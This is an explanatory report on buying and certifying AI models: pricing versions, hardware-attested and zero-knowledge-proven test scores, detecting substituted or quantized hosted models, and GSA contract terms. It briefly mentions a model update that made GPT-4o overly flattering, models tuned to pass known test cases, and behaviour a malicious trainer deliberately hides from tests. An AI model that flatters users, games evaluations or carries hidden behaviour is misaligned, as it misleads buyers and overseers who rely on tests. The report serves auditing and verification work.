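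The size of this effect depends on how the two kinds of work interact. Suppose the buyer can measure a seller's work on accuracy perfectly but cannot measure its work on robustness. In that case Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to:

best reward for an hour on accuracy = value of that hour to the buyer − value of an hour on robustness × hours of robustness work lost

Suppose an hour on accuracy is worth $300 to the buyer and an hour on robustness is worth $200. If each extra hour on accuracy takes half an hour from robustness, the best reward for an hour on accuracy is $200. If it took a full hour from equally valuable robustness work, the best reward would be zero. If work on accuracy made robustness work easier, the best reward would be more than $300.

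Making an AI model more accurate will usually not also make it more robust, since most of the training changes that Corso and colleagues studied improved one quality at a time. A developer can also make an untested quality worse, for example by training the model so closely on the tested kind of case that it does worse on others.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best contract can be a flat fee. Their example is home repair contracts, which rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. They argue that a builder who earned such a bonus would neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot easily measure. This assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus. Saig and colleagues assume that the seller will do nothing extra without one, so a flat fee produces the worst model. An established supplier with a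 reputation to protect is probably closer to the builder, and an unknown seller on a marketplace is closer to the seller in Saig's model.

Unlike the homeowner, a buyer of AI models can measure robustness and group gaps if it is willing to pay for the tests. It can avoid running every test on every delivery by announcing a list of qualities and testing one at random after the model arrives. Suppose the list has six qualities, each costs the seller $5,000 to get right, and failing a test costs the seller a $50,000 profit. Skipping one quality saves $5,000 but loses about $8,300 on average, so the seller does best to work on all six. With twelve qualities on the list, the average loss falls to about $4,200, and skipping one becomes profitable unless the buyer tests two.

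## How a marketplace can measure, certify and price quality

A marketplace can test a model once, show the result to every buyer, and let it affect the price. A buyer who tests a delivered model alone pays for the whole test and uses the result once. Few sellers let test results affect their prices today. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence Model Marketplace* warns that prices set by sellers alone can be unfair. It suggests that a new chatbot similar to ChatGPT should cost about what ChatGPT costs, plus something for any new features, but that price would not show a buyer how well the new chatbot works.

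### Pricing by accuracy alone

A seller can link price to quality by offering several versions of one model and charging less for the less accurate ones. *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (Chen, Koutris and Kumar, 2018) shows how to do this for the owner of a valuable dataset. A broker trains the best model it can on the data. For a buyer with a smaller budget, the broker adds random noise to the model's weights and charges less. Adding noise takes almost no time, unlike training a new model for each buyer. The buyer sees a curve showing the price at each level of expected error, then picks a point on it or sets a maximum price or error.

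Buyers can get around the pricing by averaging several noisy copies, which cancels part of the noise because it is as likely to push a weight up as down. For example, if a weight should be 5 and two cheap copies have it as 4.6 and 5.2, their average of 4.9 is closer than either. If the two cheap copies together cost less than a single copy as good as their average, buyers have no reason to buy the better copy. Economists call profiting from inconsistent prices like this arbitrage.

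The precision of a version is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. When a buyer combines independent copies in the best proportions, their precisions add up, so copies with precisions of 1 and 2 make a model with a precision of 3. Chen and colleagues proved that buyers cannot gain by combining versions if the price never falls as precision rises and, for any two precisions *x* and *y*:

price(*x* + *y*) ≤ price(*x*) + price(*y*)

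A version with half the noise variance can therefore cost at most twice as much.

In the paper's example, four versions have precisions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the buyers who want them value them at 100, 150, 280 and 350. With one buyer for each version, the seller's income depends on the prices as follows:

| Pricing | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
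| Each buyer's full value | 100 | 150 | 280 | 350 | 880, if nobody combines versions |
| Best single price | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| Best price in proportion to precision | 75 | 150 | 225 | 300 | 750 |
| Best prices that rule out arbitrage | 100 | 150 | 250 | 300 | 800 |

If the seller charged full value, the buyer who wants version 3 could buy versions 1 and 2 for 250, and the buyer who wants version 4 could buy version 2 twice for 300. The seller would then receive 800, as with the prices in the last row. With many versions, the best prices are hard to compute. Chen and colleagues give a fast approximate method that lost almost no income in their experiments.

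Buyers of hosted models can combine cheap products by asking several models each question and taking the majority answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A 90% accurate model that cost more than three times as much as each of them would then be hard to sell. In practice, many models learn from the same public data and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

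The study concentrates on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and its prices depend on a single error figure. A noisier version of a model may lose more accuracy for some groups of people than for others, or on damaged inputs, and its price would not reflect this.

### How Golden Grain tests a model

Weng and colleagues considered this pricing method and rejected it for Golden Grain, the marketplace they designed in 2020. Golden Grain sells models that unrelated developers trained on different data, so it needs a common test. The developers also want to keep their models secret until someone pays. The test works in five steps:

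1. The seller calculates a commitment, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. It publishes the code on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter later.
2. The seller loads the model into trusted hardware on its own computer. This is a protected area of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. The hardware recalculates the code and stops if the two codes differ.
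3. The marketplace requests a random sample of test pictures. Another seller, whom the marketplace picks at random and pays, fetches them through its own trusted hardware, which signs a fingerprint of the sample.
4. The hardware runs the model on the pictures and signs the results.
5. A program on the blockchain checks the signature, sets a price, and publishes the price and the results.

The order matters because a seller who saw the pictures first could prepare a model especially for them.

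The sale also needs no trusted intermediary. The seller stores the encrypted model, and the buyer deposits the price with a program on the blockchain. The seller's hardware then encrypts the model's decryption key so that only this buyer can read it. The program pays the seller when the key arrives, or returns the deposit if a deadline passes first.

### How Golden Grain sets a price

Golden Grain rejects any model whose accuracy is below a floor, for example 60%. Above the floor, accuracy no longer counts directly. The price depends on corruption error and flip rate, the two measures of everyday robustness that compare a model with AlexNet:

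quality = ½ × [*w* × corruption score + (1 − *w*) × flip score]

Here *w* is the weight on corruption. The formula makes sense only if the marketplace first converts the two error measures into scores where higher is better. Otherwise the least robust model would cost the most.

Weng and colleagues assume that a model's development cost rises in proportion to its quality, and that buyers will pay more for higher scores, by randomly drawn amounts. A search program then looks for the prices that earn sellers the most, assuming each buyer picks the model priced furthest below what that buyer would pay. A working marketplace would need evidence of what buyers actually pay. Golden Grain also allows each model to be sold only once, so a single buyer has to cover the whole development cost even though a second copy would cost almost nothing.

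The authors tested five existing image models:

| Model | Error on ImageNet | Error in the 100-picture test | Corruption error | Flip rate | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 29.0% | 35.0% | 84.8% | 94.6% | 2.2 hours |
| MobileNet V2 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 2.2 hours |
| NASNet Mobile | 26.1% | 36.0% | 71.8% | 82.4% | 3.2 hours |
| Inception V3 | 22.1% | 22.0% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 9.0 hours |
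| ResNet-101 | 23.2% | 29.0% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 15.5 hours |

The accuracy check used only 100 pictures, which is too few. NASNet Mobile looks like the least accurate of the five models, although it has a lower error on ImageNet than both MobileNets. With 100 pictures, a model whose true accuracy is 65% would fall below the 60% floor about one time in eight.

The robustness tests were much larger, using 7,500 damaged pictures and 31,000 frames from picture sequences. They ranked these five models in nearly the same order as the ImageNet error rates, so pricing by robustness would have changed little. The two robustness measures differ only in how they order the top two models and the bottom two. Inception V3 has a lower corruption error than ResNet-101 but a higher flip rate, so it ranks higher if corruption error gets more than about 31% of the weight. MobileNet V1 also has a lower corruption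 error than MobileNet V2 but a higher flip rate, and it ranks higher if that weight is above about 33%.

### What the hardware has to guarantee

The fees were small on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. A seller paid about 0.00006 ether (Ethereum's currency) to list a model, and a buyer paid about 0.0012 ether to complete a purchase. The main burden was the seller's computing time.

In Golden Grain, every seller needs a computer with Intel's SGX, a kind of trusted hardware. Weng and colleagues assume that SGX runs the test program faithfully and keeps its signing key secret. They do not assume that it keeps other data secret, because attackers have extracted data from such hardware by watching its timing or power use. Such leaks matter less here because the model stays on the seller's own computer during the test. A dishonest seller could make the hardware repeat a step by loading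 an old saved state, so the design keeps a counter on the blockchain that would expose this.

Golden Grain still has weaknesses. Anyone who stole the key of the hardware that fetches the test pictures could supply false ones, and the paper suggests having several machines agree on the sample. The protected memory held only about 93 megabytes, so the larger models had to swap data in and out, which is slow. Golden Grain also assumes that sellers have never seen the test pictures, but the prototype drew them from public collections. A real marketplace would need private pictures, and would have to replace them regularly or alter them at random, because a seller could submit many models just to collect them.

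*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety tests of AI models. Trusted hardware runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties one overall result to the exact model, test program and test data. The hardware can later give a user evidence that a particular answer came from the tested model. It usually slows a model modestly. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites running times of 1.05 to 2.13 times normal for two older image models.

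### Proving a score without revealing the model

A seller can avoid relying on a hardware maker by using a zero-knowledge proof, a file anyone can use to check that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. The seller publishes a code calculated from the model's weights and runs the model on a public test set. For each test case, the seller produces a proof that the model matching that code gave the reported answer. A buyer checks the proofs and counts the right answers.

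The provider can publish every answer or combine the proofs into one that shows only the final score. Publishing every answer lets a buyer work out the accuracy for each subgroup, but a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Showing only the score keeps the answers private but also hides any subgroups on which the model does poorly. South and colleagues also describe a middle option, a proof that reveals the counts of right and wrong answers of each type. A buyer can ask for these counts for each group.

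*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs about the fairness of a single decision. A bank, for example, gives each loan applicant a certificate that states a distance. Anyone whose other details lie within that distance of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their sex or nationality. To find the distance, the bank sets the protected characteristic to each possible value and works out how far the other details would have to change before the decision changed. It reports a figure no larger than the smallest result. Certificates that small changes to a picture cannot alter a model's answer give the same kind of guarantee.

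The certificate is a limited measure of fairness. A bank that rejected everyone could give every applicant a perfect certificate. If the model uses postcodes, two applicants from different neighbourhoods may differ too much for the guarantee to cover both, even if postcode mostly reflects race.

### How long proofs take

Anyone can check these proofs quickly, but making them takes the seller much longer. In the FairProof tests, making a certificate for German credit data took 1.17 minutes on average, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of two to eight neurons each. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds per picture for a small image classifier, or about 52 minutes for a test of 1,000 pictures. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, they needed 46 minutes per token.

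Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds for one run of a language model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token for a model with about 32 billion weights, which works out to 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token.

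| System | Model | Weights | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds per picture | Yes |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token | No |

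The hardware differed, so the table shows progress only roughly. At *Sable*'s speed, proving a test of 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about four to seven hours. *Sable* does not hide the weights, but it compares itself with FlashProve, which does. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each weight in use.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) described such proofs as too slow for models with tens of billions of weights. They may now be fast enough for a single test, but proving every answer to every customer would still require a lot of computation.

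Other systems prove less or something different. The lightweight method needs only milliseconds because it lets the buyer check just one path through the network, and its proofs reveal the weights along that path. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's work layer by layer, with proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers how a developer trained a model, not how well it scores. Its proofs took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

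For now, a marketplace for large language models would probably do better with trusted hardware than with zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs already suit small classifiers, such as credit-scoring models, if the seller can wait an hour for a result.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a particular model got a particular score on particular cases, but not whether those cases resemble the buyer's work or were labelled correctly. A valid proof of the sepsis model's advertised score would still have left hospitals disappointed, because the developer had defined sepsis in its own way. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven result is only as useful as the test.

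The seller may also have known the test cases in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026) showed that a model can pass a cryptographically proven test on cases its provider already knew and then do badly on new cases of the same kind. They recommend fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data. A marketplace can arrange this by making the seller commit to the model first, as Golden Grain does, and by not reusing cases that sellers have seen.

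No test or proof of this kind can rule out behaviour that a malicious trainer has deliberately hidden.

### Checking answers against rival models

A marketplace can also certify individual answers by comparing models from different owners. *Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) sends each request to a group of models that do the same job. If at least two thirds of the computers in the group agree on the result, the client gets the answer with a certificate that anyone can verify. The client can choose how close the results must be to count as agreement. A stricter limit excludes more wrong answers, but results from honest models will also fail to match more often.

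The system handled nearly 800 image requests a second on 32 graphics processors. But a buyer has to pay for several models on every request, and the models can agree on a wrong answer. The check is useful only if the owners trained their models independently on different data, which a marketplace would have to verify. Language models are harder to compare, because two good summaries of the same report can share hardly any sentences.

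### Independent testers and who pays them

*Survey of Artificial Intelligence Model Marketplace* found in 2025 that no universally accepted rules governed these marketplaces, so a certificate covers only what its issuer chose to test.

Quality checks on AI models vary widely in 2025 and 2026. AWS Marketplace relies on sellers to summarize their own results, and New York City's audit law requires an independent auditor but sets no pass mark. Princeton's reliability team and Epoch AI publish their results publicly, though on tasks they chose themselves. According to Luck and colleagues, a company that audits another's model typically shows the provider the test data, and nothing ensures that the provider has finished the model by then.

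The tester's independence depends partly on who pays, because a tester paid by the seller has a reason to please the seller to get more work. A review funded by the seller may also be narrow. The one at the hiring company pymetrics, for example, covered only seven of its models.

If each buyer pays for its own test, the tester works for the people who need an accurate result, but the buyers pay for the same work many times. If 40 buyers each paid for a $5,000 test, they would spend $200,000 in total. Sharing one test would cost each of them $125.

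The marketplace is well placed to organise the shared test, but it usually earns a commission on sales, which gives it some reason to be lenient. It can reduce this problem by choosing testers at random, paying them the same fee whatever the result, and publishing failures as well as passes. A buyer could use the shared results to cut a list of 50 models to three, then run its own acceptance test on those.

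Disputes after the sale also cost money. South and colleagues suggest that a customer who doubts an answer could demand a proof of which model produced it. The customer, the provider or whoever is wrong could pay for the proof. Charging whoever is wrong seems best, since it would cost an honest provider little and discourage customers from challenging every answer.

### Combining several scores

A marketplace that measures several qualities needs a rule for ranking models. The table gives accuracy and robustness scores out of 100 for four invented models. Its last three columns show the weighted average of the two scores when robustness counts for 10%, 20% or 40%.

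| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 81.0 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| C | 88 | 78 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| D | 92 | 68 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

A and B tie when robustness has a weight of 20%, and B scores higher at any greater weight. If the scores are the shares of right answers on clean and on damaged inputs, the weight can represent the share of the buyer's inputs that are damaged. B is then the better purchase if more than 20% of those inputs are damaged and every error is equally harmful.

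Model C is dominated, meaning that another model is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Model B is better than C on both qualities, so no buyer who cares only about these two should choose C at the same price. Removing dominated models is the safest rule because it doesn't require weighting the qualities. But it often leaves a long list, since with ten measures nearly every model will be best at something.

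No weighted average picks D, because either A or B scores higher whatever the weights. But a buyer who needs at least 91 for accuracy and 65 for robustness should choose D, the only model that meets both minimums. Minimums suit qualities for which a strong score elsewhere cannot make up for a weak one. The Princeton team recommends them for safety, and Golden Grain uses one for accuracy. The disadvantage of minimums is that they exclude a model that falls short by a single point, even if it is excellent in every other respect.

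The scale of the scores affects a weighted average too. Some rankings give the best listed model 100 on each quality and the worst 0. If only A and B are on sale, A gets 100 for accuracy and 0 for robustness, B gets the reverse, and they tie when robustness has a weight of 50%. Suppose a seller then lists a poor model with an accuracy of 45 and a robustness of 60. B's rescaled accuracy rises from 0 to 90, and A and B now tie when robustness has a weight of about 9%. Unless the scales are fixed, a seller could therefore change the ranking of two good models by listing a bad one.

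Small differences may also be due to chance. If the testers used 100 cases, A's five-point lead in accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points. The marketplace should show the margin of error and not remove a model as dominated when the difference is smaller than that margin.

A marketplace would probably serve buyers best by setting a few minimum scores, removing clearly dominated models and letting each buyer choose its own weights for comparing the rest. A single official score would suit only buyers who share the marketplace's priorities.

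### Valuing models of equal accuracy

Two models can be right equally often but differ in how certain they are. *Model Shapley* (Xu, Lam and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compares a model that assigns the right answer a probability above 90% with one that assigns it barely more than 50%. The paper's method values the more certain model more highly. It needs only the models' answers, with probabilities, so sellers can keep the models themselves secret.

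The method summarises how each model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers and measures how close this comes to a perfect expert's spread. It then uses the Shapley value, from game theory, to measure how much the model adds to the others on sale. This value is the average improvement a model brings when it joins each possible group of other models.

Suppose model A is worth 60 alone, model B is worth 50 alone, and the two are worth 80 together. A adds 60 if it is added first and 30 if it is added after B, so its value is the average, 45. B adds 50 or 20, so its value is 35. If B were an exact copy of A, each would have a value of 30.

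The number of possible groups doubles with each added model, so Xu and colleagues estimated the values from 3,745 random samples. They also trained a small program on the values of 20% of their 150 models, and it accurately predicted the rest. Buyers could use the values to choose models to combine. On a breast cancer dataset, the 15 most valuable of 50 models were enough to build a strong combined classifier.

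On a dataset of network attacks where 3 of the 23 classes made up 98% of the cases, models trained on very different amounts of data also looked alike when judged by accuracy. Valuing them class by class revealed the differences, but the researchers found that this needed about 100 test cases per class. The same approach can combine accuracy with robustness or fairness as a weighted sum, though the paper works this out only in theory.

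A marketplace should check a model's calibration before paying more for its confidence, because a seller could inflate that confidence. One test of the valuation method used image models with nearly equal accuracy and artificially increased the probability each model gave its chosen answer. The models' values rose although they had learned nothing new.

Sellers could also gain by listing copies. If the owner of A in the example lists an exact copy while B is on sale, B's value falls from 35 to 30, and the two copies of A are together worth 50, up from 45 for A alone. Golden Grain can detect identical copies by comparing their commitments, but a slightly altered copy would have a different commitment. A marketplace could catch altered copies by comparing models' answers on the same test cases and investigating any pair that makes nearly all the same mistakes.

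## What happens when a hosted model changes, and what contracts require

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A marketplace can tie its certificate to one exact file, but the provider of a hosted model can change the model after the test, so a buyer in June may be using a different version from the one that passed in March.

### How the model in use stops being the one that passed

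An announced replacement is the easiest change to plan for. Providers give many models a dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which refers to one fixed release, and retire the name when they stop running it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that this model would retire on November 30 and recommended claude-sonnet-5-5 instead. Customers had 61 days to test the successor, rewrite any instructions that no longer worked and switch over. OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing tool, Evals, to shut down on the same day, so some buyers would also have had to rebuild their tests.

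A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model too flattering and agreeable, and began to undo the update three days later. The company said its usual tests had looked good, but none measured flattery.

A hosted model can also change by accident. In August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. By Anthropic's account, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and the company's own tests did not detect the drop in quality that users were reporting. A buyer who ran a 300-case test in the first weeks would have had only two or three cases sent to the wrong servers.

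Providers can also cut the cost of running the same model by storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantization, which saves memory and often time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined companies that offer two freely available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter. Of the 36 services it could classify, 10 used weights of about 4 bits, added their own instructions to the customer's, or ignored the customer's temperature setting. Earlier work by the same team found that even the model developer's own service applied a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words. These practices aren't necessarily dishonest, but a buyer's test results for one company's version may not apply to another's.

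Substitution means serving a different model from the one the provider advertises and bills. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that the reason may be innocent, such as moving requests to a less busy model, but the customer still doesn't get what it paid for. Nobody knows how common substitution is. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found 11 whose answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. They could not tell from their test whether a service was running a cheaper model or running the right one in a cheaper way. Cai and colleagues and the API-TAIL team constructed their own substitutions, so their results show how well the checks work, not how often providers substitute models.

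### Comparing a batch of answers with the named model

A single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because two models can easily give the same reply, but a few hundred answers show patterns distinct to each model. Cai and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. The test assumes that the provider's answers come from the same probability distribution as the named model's, and the tester rejects this assumption only if the answers would be very unlikely under it.

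To run the test, a tester can collect a batch of answers from the provider and another from a trusted copy of the model, then check whether answers are more alike within a batch than between batches. Suppose the tester measures likeness by counting the positions at which two 50-token answers have the same token. Two answers from the provider match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the trusted copy, but an answer from the provider and one from the trusted copy match at only 9. The test score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. The tester then shuffles all the answers into two random piles 1,000 times and calculates the score each time. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles score 6 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

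The other way is to score each answer by how probable it is under the named model. A tester with a copy of the model can feed it the provider's answer and read the probability it gave to each token. Suppose that at 30 points in an answer the model would choose one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. An answer from that model should contain the less likely word about 3 times, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so an answer that contains it 8 times is 3 standard deviations too high. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so instead of counting, the tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and compares the total with what the model should produce.

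### Which methods work

In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested how well each of the main methods could detect the subtlest change, running the same model at lower precision.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise the model's writing | Many sample answers | 49% to 52% accurate at telling 8-bit from full precision, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | Nothing else | Usually gives the family and developer, but right about size or precision less than 5% of the time |
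| Compare two batches of answers | A trusted copy of the model | Some success with larger models, little with smaller ones |
| Compare answers at temperature zero | A trusted copy of the model | Answers from real providers never matched the local copy exactly |
| Compare benchmark scores | Published scores | Detects a much smaller model but rarely lower precision |
| Compare token probabilities | A trusted copy, and a provider that returns probabilities | The strongest software method |

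The recognition program is more accurate when the models differ more. Earlier researchers using the same method correctly distinguished models from different families about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time.

Small changes in benchmark scores are hard to detect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. By the formula for gaps between groups, a tester would need about 247,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 8-billion-weight version scored 62.76%, and about 140 answers from each model would be enough to detect that gap. But lower precision can do more harm on other tests. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's score fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, although Cai and colleagues ran that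 test only four times.

Token probabilities reveal more than text because they change whenever the weights do, though the tester must allow for small shifts caused by different hardware and software. In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed returned some probabilities, while Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably for everyone against a determined provider. They consider trusted hardware the most robust answer, and an 8-billion-weight model running on it lost less than 3% of its output speed when many requests arrived at once. However, a customer can't add trusted hardware to the provider's computers.

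### API-TAIL

API-TAIL, released in October 2026, needs only the text of the provider's answers, though the tester must have the named model's weights. It deals with a problem that undermined earlier methods. Honest providers run the same model in different ways, so a tester who compares answers with one reference copy can mistake an unusual temperature or an added instruction for a different model.

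The tester sends 200 different requests and scores how surprising each answer is under the named model, measured in standard deviations. A provider's settings usually make the whole batch a little more or less surprising, so API-TAIL finds the single temperature at which the 200 scores add up to about zero. Using the scores at that temperature, it counts the answers that are still more than 3 standard deviations too surprising. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, a batch from the named model would contain 0.3 such answers on average.

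Real scores don't follow it exactly, so the tester sets the limit by experiment. The tester runs its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings, simulates honest audits for each, and finds the count that 95% of those audits do not exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the limit.

The paper tested this on the 26 services that had not added instructions, cut precision to about 4 bits or ignored the temperature setting. It used two kinds of request, with answers of up to 30 tokens or up to 400. The highest false alarm rate at any honest service was 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from a different model, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, and the median detection rate was 99%. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

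The three failures all involved the previous release of the same model, at the same size, and in one of them the test detected nothing. A buyer should therefore also keep running its own acceptance test, which measures whether the answers are good enough regardless of which model wrote them. If an older release passes the buyer's test, the buyer may have grounds to dispute the price but probably not the quality of the answers.

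The researchers also ran adapted versions of two earlier tests with the same limit on false alarms. Neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The comparison may be unfair, since both tests were built to compare against a single reference, but a buyer would probably have used them that way too.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 services substitute models. A test that detects 90% of these and has a 5% false alarm rate would flag 45 dishonest services and about 48 honest ones, so roughly half the accusations would be wrong. If the tester repeats the test on the flagged services with new requests, about 41 dishonest and 2 honest ones would remain flagged.

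Repeating a test produces more false alarms, just as adding measures does. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, testing one honest provider weekly for a year has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The sensible response to an alarm is to test again, then ask the provider what it changed, since a new default instruction or a software update is a likely explanation.

### Models whose weights are secret

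API-TAIL needs a model's weights, so nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can run it on those companies' leading models. A customer can instead save a few hundred answers when it accepts the model and later compare them with new answers to the same questions. This comparison can show that something has changed, but not which model the provider is using or whether the first answers came from the right one.

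A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an outside auditor gives each model a secret list of words before the service starts and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often. The extra words appear in the short reasoning summary that many services show beside an answer. The auditor later counts the listed words in a summary and compares the total with what the claimed model normally produces. The method reliably told apart models of different families and sizes, with few false alarms and no real loss of answer quality. Because it watermarks only the summary, it cannot by itself prove which model wrote the answer.

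Few providers are likely to accept this without a reason, and a large customer can supply one in its contract.

### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for American federal agencies. Its clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots, agents, document tools and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

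GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before the formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the memo that authorises these deviations (RGO-2026-01), requires GSA's buyers to use the new text in new contracts from the effective date and allows them to use it earlier. They may add it to an existing contract if the vendor gets something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule.

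These are the terms that matter most for a model that changes after the sale:

| Situation | What the contractor owes the agency | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor replaces or retires a model | Access to the old and new models at the same time, with documentation, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Another company retires a model that the contractor resells | Notice within five business days of hearing about it, and access to the successor once it is available | "Best efforts" for the access |
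| A change makes the model materially worse | Notice within seven calendar days, describing the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| The agency wants to test | The right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed | "Best efforts" to supply tools and interfaces |

The third row covers changes that increase biased output, weaken safety guardrails, or reduce performance or truthfulness.

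A contractor that makes a sensible attempt to keep both models running and fails has probably kept its promise. Zava therefore advises private buyers who copy the clause to ask when the overlap starts and which address they can send test requests to. The limit on resold models could matter more, because many contractors build on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and don't control when the provider retires it.

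The agency receives the seven-day notice after the harm has happened. Suppose a contractor takes 30 days to discover that an update raised an agent's error rate by 2 percentage points, and another seven to report it. An agency that handles 10,000 requests a month would have about 250 extra errors by then. A contractor that tests less will find fewer problems and owe fewer notices. An agency that runs its own monthly test does not depend on the contractor to notice a rise in errors.

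The right to benchmark the deployed system is therefore the most useful of the four terms. A test of the bare model would miss problems in the vendor's instructions, filters or settings. Zava suggests using this right during the pilot, before the buyer signs a long contract. The agency can also suspend the model at any time. GSA's earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

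### Is 30 days enough?

If a person takes ten minutes to grade an answer, a 300-case test takes 50 hours. One person can finish that well within 30 days, but only just within 15. The fairness test that looks for a drop from 90% to 85%, with 683 positive cases in each of two groups, would take about 228 hours, or nearly six weeks for one person, so the buyer would need more graders or a smaller test. Zava argues that an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own test suite.

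The buyer can detect small differences more easily by testing both models on the same cases than by testing each on a separate sample. For example, the old model might get 276 of 300 cases right and the new one 264. If 18 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the new model is almost certainly worse on this kind of work, because a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. If 42 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 12 cases, but chance would produce a split that uneven about a fifth of the time. A buyer that has saved the old model's answers needs access only to the new model for this comparison. A period when both models are available is still valuable for testing fresh cases and for running the models side by side on live work.

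A private contract can go further than GSA's clause and require each replacement model to pass the test the original passed. With 300 cases and a pass mark of 268, a model that is 92% accurate has a 96% chance of passing. If the vendor replaces the model four times a year with equally good ones, the chance that at least one fails is about 15%. The contract should therefore allow a second test on new cases, and say whether the buyer can end the contract without penalty if the replacement fails again.

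### What "unbiased AI" means

A 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that the model should not slant its answers toward a political doctrine.

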